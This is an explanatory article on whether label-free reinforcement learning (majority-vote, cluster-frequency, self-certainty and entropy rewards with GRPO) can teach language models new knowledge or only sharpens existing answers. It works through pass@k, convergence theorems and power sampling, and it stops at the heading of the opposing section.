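# Can label-free reinforcement learning teach a language model anything new?

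## How a model is trained without an answer key

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model without correct answers to check against. The model answers a question several times. A formula scores those answers, using only the answers themselves or the model's probabilities, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Some formulas reward an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question, while others reward the model for being confident. Researchers have tried the method mostly on school and competition mathematics, and less often on science questions and programming.

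Researchers are interested in training without an answer key largely because answer keys are expensive to produce. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning needs expert-written solutions for mathematics, and thorough test suites and somewhere to run them for code. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, raise a longer-term problem: reliable answers may be very hard to get once models match or pass human experts in a field. A model that could learn from its own answers would avoid both problems. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training can teach a model anything new or only makes better use of what it already has.

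### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model takes in text and puts out a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again, and carries on until the model emits an end marker. The probability of a whole response y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

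π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For any question, the model defines a probability distribution over every possible response. Each complete response drawn from this distribution is a *rollout*. Eight rollouts for the same question will usually differ in wording, and often in their final answer.

In an invented example, a weak model is asked how many positive whole numbers divide 60 exactly. It gives the correct answer, 12, in 25% of its rollouts. It most often answers 10 (62.5%), because it overlooks 1 and 60, and sometimes answers 11 (12.5%), because it overlooks only 60. Reinforcement learning changes these percentages. The *base model* is the model before this training, even if it has already been through other kinds of training.

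### One step of GRPO

Most experiments in this area use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model). It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One training step goes like this:

1. For each question in a batch, draw a group of G rollouts from the current model.
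2. Give each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
4. Adjust the model's parameters θ in the direction Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), summed over all the questions in the batch.

The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of rollout i fastest. Training moves the parameters in this direction when the rollout's advantage is positive, so rollouts that scored above their group's average become more likely. When the advantage is negative, training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so rollouts that scored below the average become less likely.

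The older algorithm PPO trained a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage then depends entirely on how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt, which is why people tend to run GRPO with many samples per question. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per question, while Zhao and colleagues drew 7 for each of 128 problems.

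The full objective restrains changes to the model in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to keep shifting a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when the rollouts were drawn. The objective also penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model and a fixed reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04, Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 by default, and some label-free methods omit it.

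If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and that question contributes nothing to the step. This happens often. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) scored 16 rollouts on each of 256 questions against the correct answers, and only 164 of the groups contained both right and wrong responses. All questions share the same parameters, so a step taken because of the divisor question also slightly changes what the model does with every other question.

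### Rewards with and without an answer key

GRPO works with any reward, so ordinary and label-free training differ in step 2. A *verified reward* comes from an automatic check against something known to be right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For programs, the check is usually a set of tests the code must pass. In mathematics, it normally covers only the final answer, so a response that reaches the correct answer of 12 through bad reasoning still gets a 1.

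He et al. sort label-free rewards into two families, *ensemble-based* and *certainty-based*. Ensemble-based rewards compare several rollouts, while certainty-based rewards come from the model's token probabilities. He et al. separate both from rewards that need no human labels but use something outside the model, such as running a program or checking a proof. Unless stated otherwise, "label-free" here means the two families that use only the model's outputs.

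**Majority vote.** The best-known ensemble reward comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, so named because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Let aᵢ be the final answer of rollout i, and let â be the most common answer in the group. Then

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = â, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Majority voting computes the verified reward using the model's most common answer in place of the correct one. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 rollouts for the vote and train on 32 of them. The vote is repeated during training, so the chosen answer can change as the model does. Despite the name "majority", the winning answer needs only more votes than any other and may have far less than half. With a weak model, the leading answer can even be decided by chance, and Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need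 Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, skip any question on which no two rollouts agree.

The vote relies on the assumption that an answer is more likely to be correct when independent samples agree on it. This is reasonable if wrong reasoning leads to many different answers while correct reasoning leads to one, because the most common answer will then tend to be right even when most rollouts are wrong. The assumption fails when one particular mistake is easy to make, as with the forgotten 1 and 60.

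**Cluster frequency.** Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. EMPO, the method of Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, loosens this by grouping the G responses into clusters that mean the same thing, with pattern-matching rules for mathematics and a small language model for free-form text. Each response earns its cluster's share of the group:

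rᵢ = (number of responses in the cluster of rollout i) / G.

If five of eight responses share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, their rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 respectively, so less common answers still get partial credit. Training on this reward lowers the *semantic entropy*, which measures how spread out the meanings are and equals −Σ p log p, where p is each cluster's share of the responses. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that low semantic entropy tends to accompany accuracy. They also recognise that a model could raise its reward by settling on a frequent wrong answer, so they train only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold removes questions on which the model is close to guessing, and the lower one removes questions on which its answers already mostly agree.

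**Self-certainty.** Certainty-based rewards can score a rollout without comparing final answers at all. INTUITOR, the method of Zhao and colleagues, looks at the next-token distribution at each position of a response and measures its distance from the uniform distribution U, under which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. For a response of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, with pₜ(v) the probability of token v at position t,

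self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v)).

The score is zero when the model gives every possible next token equal probability, and it rises as the predictions become more peaked. GRPO uses this score in place of the usual reward, still subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The premise is that models are often less confident on unfamiliar material, and that higher confidence often goes with correctness. Zhao and colleagues chose this measure over plain entropy partly because earlier work had found it less biased toward long responses.

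**Negative entropy.** Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use the entropy of the same distributions, with the sign reversed so that less uncertainty earns more:

r = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v).

One label-free method is called RENT. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another, EM-RL, whose only reward is negative entropy. He and colleagues describe two versions of EM-RL. One calculates entropy token by token, and the other averages the log-probabilities of only the tokens the model sampled.

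Self-certainty and negative entropy both reward peaked predictions, but they are different quantities. If a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.43 and entropy is 0.94, using natural logarithms. If the probabilities change to 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, the top token is no more likely, but self-certainty triples to 1.32 while entropy falls by only about a quarter, to 0.70. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how small the probabilities of unlikely tokens are.

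Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that confidence does not guarantee correctness. They justify using it as a reward because accuracy and confidence rose together in their runs. The link was closest for the last few tokens of a response, near the final answer, while early tokens showed little connection. This is a weakness of any reward that averages over the whole response, because a rollout can score well for predictable phrasing and still reach a wrong answer. But the reward can be applied to long free-form text, where there may be nothing to vote on.

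### Eight answers, scored two ways

Suppose two models each answer the divisor question eight times. The stronger one gives 12 five times, 10 twice and 11 once. The weaker one gives 10 five times, 12 twice and 11 once. The table shows each rollout's reward, followed by its advantage. To keep the arithmetic simple, the advantage here is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, a variant some researchers use.

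| Model | Answer | Rollouts | Verified reward | Advantage | Majority-vote reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 12 (correct) | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Stronger | 10 | 2 | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Stronger | 11 | 1 | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Weaker | 10 | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Weaker | 12 (correct) | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Weaker | 11 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.625 |

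For the stronger model, the two rewards are identical, so the answer key would have added nothing to this step. For the weaker model, the vote gives the two rollouts that reached the correct answer, 12, an advantage of −0.625, whereas an answer key would have given them +0.75. Cluster frequency would also penalize the correct answer, but less strongly, with advantages of about +0.16 for 10, −0.22 for 12 and −0.34 for 11.

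The effect on the probabilities is easiest to see in a toy model that stores one adjustable score per answer. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. A training step adds to each answer's score the step size times the summed advantages of the rollouts that gave that answer. If the toy model starts with the weaker model's percentages given earlier and the step size is 0.1, the verified reward raises the chance of answering 12 from 25% to about 30%. The majority vote lowers it to about 20% and raises the chance of answering 10 from 62.5% to 69%, which makes 10 a little more likely to win the next vote.

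A larger group does not fix this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, the model's more likely answer is correct if each rollout is right more than half the time, and wrong if each is right less than half the time. Sampling more rollouts only makes the vote more likely to pick that answer. If each rollout is right 60% of the time, a vote of 7 picks the right answer about 71% of the time and a vote of 63 about 95%. At 40%, the votes pick the wrong answer at those same rates.

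Sometimes no answer in the group is correct. A verified reward is then zero for all eight rollouts, and the question drops out of the training step. A majority-vote reward still favors the most common wrong answer, unless all the wrong answers are the same. Roy and colleagues saw this with a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Early in training, its groups often contained no correct response, so the vote could only produce a wrong label.

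The toy model has a separate set of scores for each question, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every question, a difference that matters a great deal in the dispute. With shared parameters, the change in the weaker model's chance of answering 12 also depends on the other questions in the batch.

### Pass@k and maj@k

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show whether a model never finds the answer 12 or finds it occasionally. Researchers therefore use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

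They also gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the c that are correct. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample selections that contain no correct answer. For the weaker model above, n = 8 and c = 2, so pass@4 is 1 − C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.25 and compute 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

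*Maj@k* is the accuracy of the most common answer among k samples. For the weaker model's eight answers, the two measures already differ widely at k = 3. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight answers. The correct answer, 12, appears at least once in 36 of them, so pass@3 is 0.64, but it wins the vote outright in 6, or 11%. (Ten more are three-way ties.) With all eight answers, pass@8 is 1 and maj@8 is 0. Pass@k at large k therefore measures *coverage*, the set of questions a model can solve within a stated number of tries. It corresponds to having someone who can recognise the right answer when they see it. Maj@k doesn't require such a person, so it is closer to what a user without an answer key could get.

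Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing reaches 99% by k = 16. Guessing is a milder problem on questions with short numerical answers, but Yue and colleagues still read the reasoning in a sample of correct responses to the hardest problems to see how many were lucky guesses. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred, since extra variety helps when only one success is needed. Comparisons between models at large k therefore depend partly on how varied their answers are.

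### Elicitation and knowledge creation

These measures allow working definitions of the two outcomes in dispute. *Elicitation* means making a model reliably give correct answers that it could already produce within a feasible number of samples. Training that took the weaker model from 25% to 90% on the divisor question would be elicitation. *Knowledge creation* means enabling a model to give correct answers that it could not previously produce within a stated number of samples.

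The definition has to include the stated number of tries. Yue and colleagues remark that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution in an astronomical number of tries, and then nothing could count as new. They treat 128 or 1,024 samples as realistic, but the choice of number can still change the conclusion. If a base model has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem on each try, its pass@256 is about 2.5% and its pass@100,000 is over 99.9%. Training that makes this model reliable would look like knowledge creation if the limit were 256 tries, but like elicitation if it were 100,000.

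The debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new predates label-free rewards. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning had raised its model's maj@k but left pass@k unchanged, and suggested that training had promoted correct answers already among the model's likely ones. There are now three positions on label-free training. The first, held by He and colleagues, is that it *sharpens* the model, moving probability toward answers the model already favours. Zhang and colleagues describe their own method in similar terms. Wilson and colleagues reply that this reasoning considers one question at a time, while training sums over many questions that share parameters, so wrong votes can largely cancel and information can pass from one question to another. Zuo and colleagues report trained models that beat the base model's own majority vote. The third position is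 that much of the measured gain has little to do with reasoning, and comes from models learning the expected answer format or recalling problems from pretraining.

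## The case that it only surfaces what the model already has

He and colleagues hold the sharpening view because the reward treats a confident wrong answer the same as a confident correct one. Accuracy rises if the answers a model favors at the start are mostly right and falls if they are mostly wrong. In both cases, the model gets no outside information about the right answers.

An earlier version of the argument comes from information theory. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point to the data-processing inequality, a theorem under which processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. If a model's parameters held no information about the answer to a question, a procedure that works only with the model's outputs could not supply any. Huang and colleagues conclude that when self-training helps, it does so by reducing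 the computation needed to reach "hidden knowledge" that the model already has but rarely reaches through ordinary sampling.

This view allows for large gains. If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its rollouts and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers, sharpening alone could raise its accuracy on that question to nearly 100%.

### What repeated voting does to one question

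He and colleagues work out where majority voting leads on a single question. They start from the standard training objective, which is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, so that β sets the price of moving away from the reference. At the best distribution π*, the quantity r − β log(π*/π_ref) has to be equal for all responses, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Solving for π* gives

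π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a majority-vote reward, the exponential is exp(1/β) for responses with the winning answer and 1 for all others. If p is the winning answer's total probability, a full update multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). He and colleagues then make the updated model the new reference, hold another vote and update again. If the same answer wins every time, k full updates multiply its odds by exp(k/β), so its probability tends to 1 as k grows, whatever the value of β.

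Their theorem rests on two assumptions. One is a stable majority: the answer that wins the first vote also wins every later vote. The other is effective learning: each update raises that answer's probability. Real training takes one gradient step per vote and gets only part of the way to π*, so the proof needs slightly more than the second assumption as the theorem states it. Each step has to cover at least some fixed fraction of the remaining distance, since a probability can rise forever and still level off below 1. Given this, the winning answer's probability converges to 1 geometrically, and the model converges to

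π_∞(y | x) = π_base(y | x) / (total base probability of responses with the initial majority answer)

for responses that end in the initial majority answer, and to zero for every other response.

This limit is the base model conditioned on giving its initial majority answer. You could get the same distribution without training by sampling the base model and discarding every rollout with a different answer. The base model could already write every response that remains, and those responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another. For a single question, this is close to the strongest form of the sharpening view.

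Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5, the correct answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. If β is 1, each full update multiplies the leading answer's odds by e, about 2.72.

| Full updates | Leading wrong answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answer | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.108 | 0.940 |
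| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.062 |

At the start, 16 tries almost always include the correct answer. After five updates, they include it only about 6% of the time. The correct answer and the less common wrong one stay in the ratio 3 to 2 throughout, because the vote rewards neither. A verified reward would have multiplied the correct answer's odds and taken it from 0.3 to about 0.98. If the answer that started at 0.5 had been correct, the same five votes would have raised accuracy from 50% to 99%, and anyone watching the run would have seen exactly the same rewards.

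He and colleagues checked the prediction on four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, training on each separately with 1,024 rollouts per step. The winning answers started with only 7% to 15% of the rollouts and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. The winning answer did not change on any of the four problems, so a very small initial lead can evidently be enough for an answer to take over.

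The odds keep multiplying only because the reference moves with the model. Many training setups keep the base model as the reference throughout, so the factor exp(1/β) applies only once. With β = 1, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 0.73. In practice, β is usually so small that a fixed reference offers little protection. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, so a reward difference of 1 gives a factor of exp(25), or about 72 billion. He and colleagues left the penalty out of their default runs, and adding it with a weight of 0.005 delayed the eventual decline in accuracy by only about 40 steps.

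The theorem covers majority voting. For other rewards, He and colleagues give a proof sketch that assumes the more probable response always gets the higher reward. Training then widens the gap in probability, which maintains or widens the gap in reward. Cluster frequency and the probability of the whole response meet this condition. Self-certainty does not, as they acknowledge, because even a very improbable response can pass through sharply peaked next-token distributions. They still expect self-certainty to sharpen the model because it directly rewards peaked distributions, but they support this with an informal argument and experiments rather than a theorem.

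### Why more votes do not help

Collecting more votes only makes the model's most likely answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise by splitting the error of a vote into two parts, again for questions with two possible answers. One part is sampling error, where the winner among m rollouts differs from the model's most likely answer. The other is a wrong population majority, where the model's most likely answer is itself wrong.

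Let ρ be the chance that a single rollout is correct, and V the chance that the vote misses the model's most likely answer. Then

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

If ρ is 0.1 away from one half, this bound is 0.28 at 64 rollouts and about 0.000006 at 600. As sampling error vanishes, the share of questions with wrong labels approaches the share on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. The paper's upper bound on the trained model's error also includes that second share, and adding training examples doesn't change it.

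If the model gives the correct answer less often than a wrong one, the correct answer can win the vote only through sampling error. In the three-answer example above, it wins a vote of eight rollouts outright about 16% of the time. With 64 rollouts, this falls to about 3%.

The paper describes a wrong population majority as "generally unidentifiable" without outside supervision. For example, a model might answer A in 60% of its rollouts and B in 40% on each of two questions, where A is correct on one and B is correct on the other. A formula that uses only these percentages must reward both questions the same way, so it will get one of them wrong. Strong agreement between rollouts doesn't show that the majority is right either. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, produced rollouts whose average agreement with the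 vote approached 100%. The voted answers were nearly all wrong throughout, and accuracy ended at zero.

For this reason, the proposed training method deals only with sampling error, by making smaller updates on questions where the vote is close. But the two-question argument depends on looking at each question by itself. A model's behavior on other questions might help show which answer is right, and the opposing position builds on this possibility.

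### When the two leading answers are close

The assumption of a stable majority is least safe when two answers start out nearly level, because a few lucky votes can then put the runner-up ahead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. They describe training on a question as a short race. Early on, random sampling moves the gap between the two leading answers back and forth. Once one answer has a clear lead, it wins most votes, and each win adds to its lead. The outcome is usually determined long before the model's answers look settled.

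They first take a toy model in which every answer has its own adjustable score, like the one in the divisor example. Let g be the initial gap between the two leaders' scores, η the step size, and σ a constant that they compute from the randomness of the votes. For small steps,

P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ(g / (σ√η)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an exact tie, the chance is one half. In one of their simulations, with ten options, eight rollouts per vote and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up started slightly behind and won 30% of the time. For any fixed gap, smaller steps make an upset less likely, because the luck of single votes averages out before it can matter. The stable majority of He and colleagues is thus a good approximation when the gap is large compared with σ√η.

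In a real network the answers share parameters, so a vote that lowers a third answer's score also moves the two leaders' scores, usually by different amounts. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. In their closed-form approximation, it adds a shift B to the gap g, and the runner-up's chance becomes 1 − Φ((g + B)/(σ√η)), with σ recalculated for the network. They can compute B before training from the initial gradients of the answer scores.

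To test the idea, the researchers took three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters and chose 500 questions for each from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten lettered options per question. Each main run trained a model on one question until some letter reached a probability of 95%. Before any run began, the researchers made their forecasts by simulating the training with the interactions between answers held at their starting values.

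The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecasts scored between 0.117 and 0.159, depending on the model and the training setup. A logistic regression fitted to the outcomes of these same runs scored 0.057 to 0.084 worse. The formula with the shift B came within about 0.002 of the full simulation on runs where two answers stayed ahead of the rest. Leaving out B made the forecasts much worse. The forecast probabilities were somewhat too extreme for two of the models and not extreme enough for the third.

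These results mostly support the surfacing view, except that the winning answer need not be the initial leader. An upset can even help, since for the smallest Qwen model the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. But Hwang and colleagues could predict the winner quite well from only the base model, the step size and the number of rollouts, without knowing which answer was correct. In sets of questions that they went on training on for 300 steps, the model's answer did not change on any of the 1,792 questions that had already locked in.

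The initially leading answer wins less often when many questions are trained together. It won on 68% of questions when 64 shared a run, compared with 83% when each question had its own run. Hwang and colleagues had forecast 67%, so the shift is predictable, but "the initial majority wins" is only a rough rule when the top answers start close together and the batch is large. Their experiments also did not test long reasoning, since each answer was a single letter, and they used neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

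### Twenty-five problems, trained one at a time

He and colleagues also looked for sharpening directly, by training a model on a single problem and checking whether its answer changed. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500, for 100 epochs with eight rollouts at a time. The reward was based on confidence rather than a vote, and was the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. They judged each copy by its greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most likely next token.

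The greedy answer went from wrong to right on only two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

These cases differed in how consistently the highest-reward rollout was correct. On the two problems that the model learned to answer correctly, its greedy answer was wrong at first, but its most confident rollout was usually right. On the problem it got worse at, the most confident rollout switched between right and wrong during training. So even in the two corrections, the model moved toward an answer that it already favored but that greedy decoding did not produce.

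Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Choosing the most likely token at every step is guaranteed to find a model's most likely response only if that response has a probability above one half. Otherwise, the first few tokens can lead away from that response.

The test found 3 changes in only 25 problems, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 30%. It also used a different reward from the one in the theorem, so it is better evidence for the general idea of sharpening than for the theorem itself. Because each problem had its own copy of the model, the test could not measure how training on one problem would affect another.

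### Hidden knowledge, and how hard it is to reach

Huang and colleagues use computational difficulty to explain why a model would need training to get at knowledge it already has. Calculating the probability a model assigns to a given response is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. A model can therefore be better at judging responses than at writing them, and self-training uses its judgments to improve the responses it writes.

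By definition, a sharpened model puts a probability of at least 1 − δ on the base model's most likely response, for all but a fraction ε of questions. The definition doesn't require that response to be correct. Whether sharpening raises accuracy depends on whether a model's most likely responses also tend to be the best ones, which has to be tested empirically.

For their main results, the reward is the log-probability of a response under the base model. Putting this into the formula for π* gives

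π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

The optimum is the base distribution raised to a power and rescaled. With β = 1 the power is 2, so three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A smaller β gives a higher power and puts more of the probability on the most likely response. Because this reward ranks whole responses, it can favor a different answer than a vote would. A correct answer that the model words in a hundred different ways might win the vote even though each wording is less likely than a wrong answer that the model always words the same way.

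Huang and colleagues tested the condition by drawing 50 responses per question and keeping the one with the highest probability under the model. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding. On competition mathematics, the correct responses of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. They then trained some of the models on the selected responses, which gave a lasting improvement without the extra sampling.

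Huang and colleagues also show that responses the base model rarely produces can take many samples to surface. They prove that an algorithm that can only sample responses and read off their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to the coverage coefficient C. This coefficient is the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the base model's probability of giving its most likely response. If that probability is 1 in 10 for half the questions and 1 in 1,000 for the rest, C is 505.

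The same paper makes an exception for reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses. This method can work with less coverage if what it learns from some responses is also informative about others. The exception matters because the definitions of elicitation and knowledge creation depend on a stated number of samples. The data-processing inequality rules out new information, but not computation that makes a practically unreachable answer easy to reach. A training method could therefore satisfy the inequality and still count as knowledge creation at a limit of 1,024 samples.

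### Similar gains without any training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, then sampling from a sharpened version of the base model should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their target is the power distribution, in which each whole response's probability is proportional to π_base(y | x)^α, with α greater than 1. Huang and colleagues arrived at the same family of distributions, with 1 + 1/β in place of α.

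Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately and ignores where the token leads, so it differs from sampling from the power distribution. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same solution. The second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three different solutions, each with an overall probability of 0.2. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the first opening a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first has a 57% chance of being sampled. At the matching temperature, the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the first has only a 31% chance. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution helps reasoning because it favors openings that lead to a single highly probable solution.

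Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. Their program writes a response in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and keeps either the old version or the new one, favoring more probable versions. If the program ran long enough, its outputs would follow the power distribution.

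They compared this sampling method with GRPO on three models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. It almost matched GRPO on MATH-500, which resembles GRPO's training material, and could do better on programming problems and a test of general helpfulness. Its answers also stayed more varied, so its pass@k was well above GRPO's. The model's parameters never changed, so it is hard to argue that the sampler taught it anything. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) later made the sampling more than ten times faster, and its introduction concludes more generally that the reasoning abilities people credit to reinforcement learning are largely latent in the base model.

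That conclusion goes a little further than the comparison allows. Two methods can reach the same score by solving different problems or by working in different ways, so the result shows only that sharpening could account for much of the gain from GRPO.

There is also evidence against the power-distribution explanation. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the samplers do not get close to their target with a realistic amount of computing. One sampler tracks 64 partial responses at once, but within 64 tokens only about eight still had meaningful weight. A much simpler program that periodically keeps and copies the most probable partial responses reproduced most of the gains. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers work by picking out responses to which the model already assigns high probability. Their conclusion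 undermines the theory behind the samplers but fits the surfacing view very well.

They then trained models to closely match the power distribution. The reward was the base model's own log-probabilities, so this is a form of label-free reinforcement learning. Training beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already fairly well suited to the task.

There is a simple formula for when sharpening helps. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a gap δ(α), the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the power distribution. If A is the accuracy at a given α, differentiating shows that

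dA/dα = A(1 − A) · δ(α).

More sharpening raises accuracy as long as correct responses are on average more probable than wrong ones, and lowers it when they are less probable. Sharpening alone can therefore raise and then lower accuracy on a single question. For example, a question might have one correct response with probability 0.25, one wrong response with probability 0.3, and 45 other wrong responses with probability 0.01 each. Accuracy starts at 25%. At α = 2 it is 40%, because sharpening has made the 45 rare wrong responses much less likely. At α = 4 it has fallen to 33%, and it approaches zero as α grows further, because the most probable response is wrong.

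In the same example, increasing α from 1 to 2 raises pass@4 from 0.68 to 0.87. Talwar and colleagues found that a modest amount of training toward the power distribution also raised pass@k in real models. A higher pass@k at a small or moderate k is therefore compatible with pure sharpening, so demonstrating new knowledge requires looking at questions that the base model fails even with a very large number of samples.

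### From one question to a whole training run

The mathematics behind this position mostly concerns one question at a time. He and colleagues prove that repeated voting on a question locks the model into its initial majority answer, given their two assumptions and a model whose answers to that question can change freely. The analysis of vote error applies to one update, with the model held fixed and only two possible answers. Hwang and colleagues extend their law to questions that share parameters, but only for single-token answers.

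He and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from this, that rewards computed from a model's own outputs cannot keep pushing it beyond what it already knows. That conclusion requires an extra premise, that what holds for each question separately also holds for a run over thousands of questions. One of their own experiments shows the gap between the per-question result and the broader conclusion. They collected eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the rewards by a single vote, and made 1,024 updates on them. Agreement with the vote reached 100%, as the formula for π* predicts. Accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside the training data fell to zero, which the formula doesn't address because no vote was taken on those problems.

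The evidence for the broader conclusion is therefore mainly experimental. Nearly all of the training setups that He and colleagues tried on large datasets improved at first and later got worse, as one would expect if the model were using up the correct preferences it started with and then entrenching its errors. But some findings don't fit this explanation. He and colleagues also found that training on wrongly answered problems can correct the answers to others. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* reports models that learned to solve a few problems on which the initial vote had been wrong, so the questions a model can solve by voting at the start don't strictly limit what it can learn to solve.

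He and colleagues can explain such cases by saying that training sharpens general habits, and that a habit strengthened on one problem may happen to be the right one for another. This is plausible and keeps the central idea that everything useful was already in the base model, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem. The theorem predicts which answer the model will end up giving to each question, while the weaker claim is consistent with almost any improvement except correct answers that the base model could not have found in a feasible number of tries.

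## The case that it can teach something new

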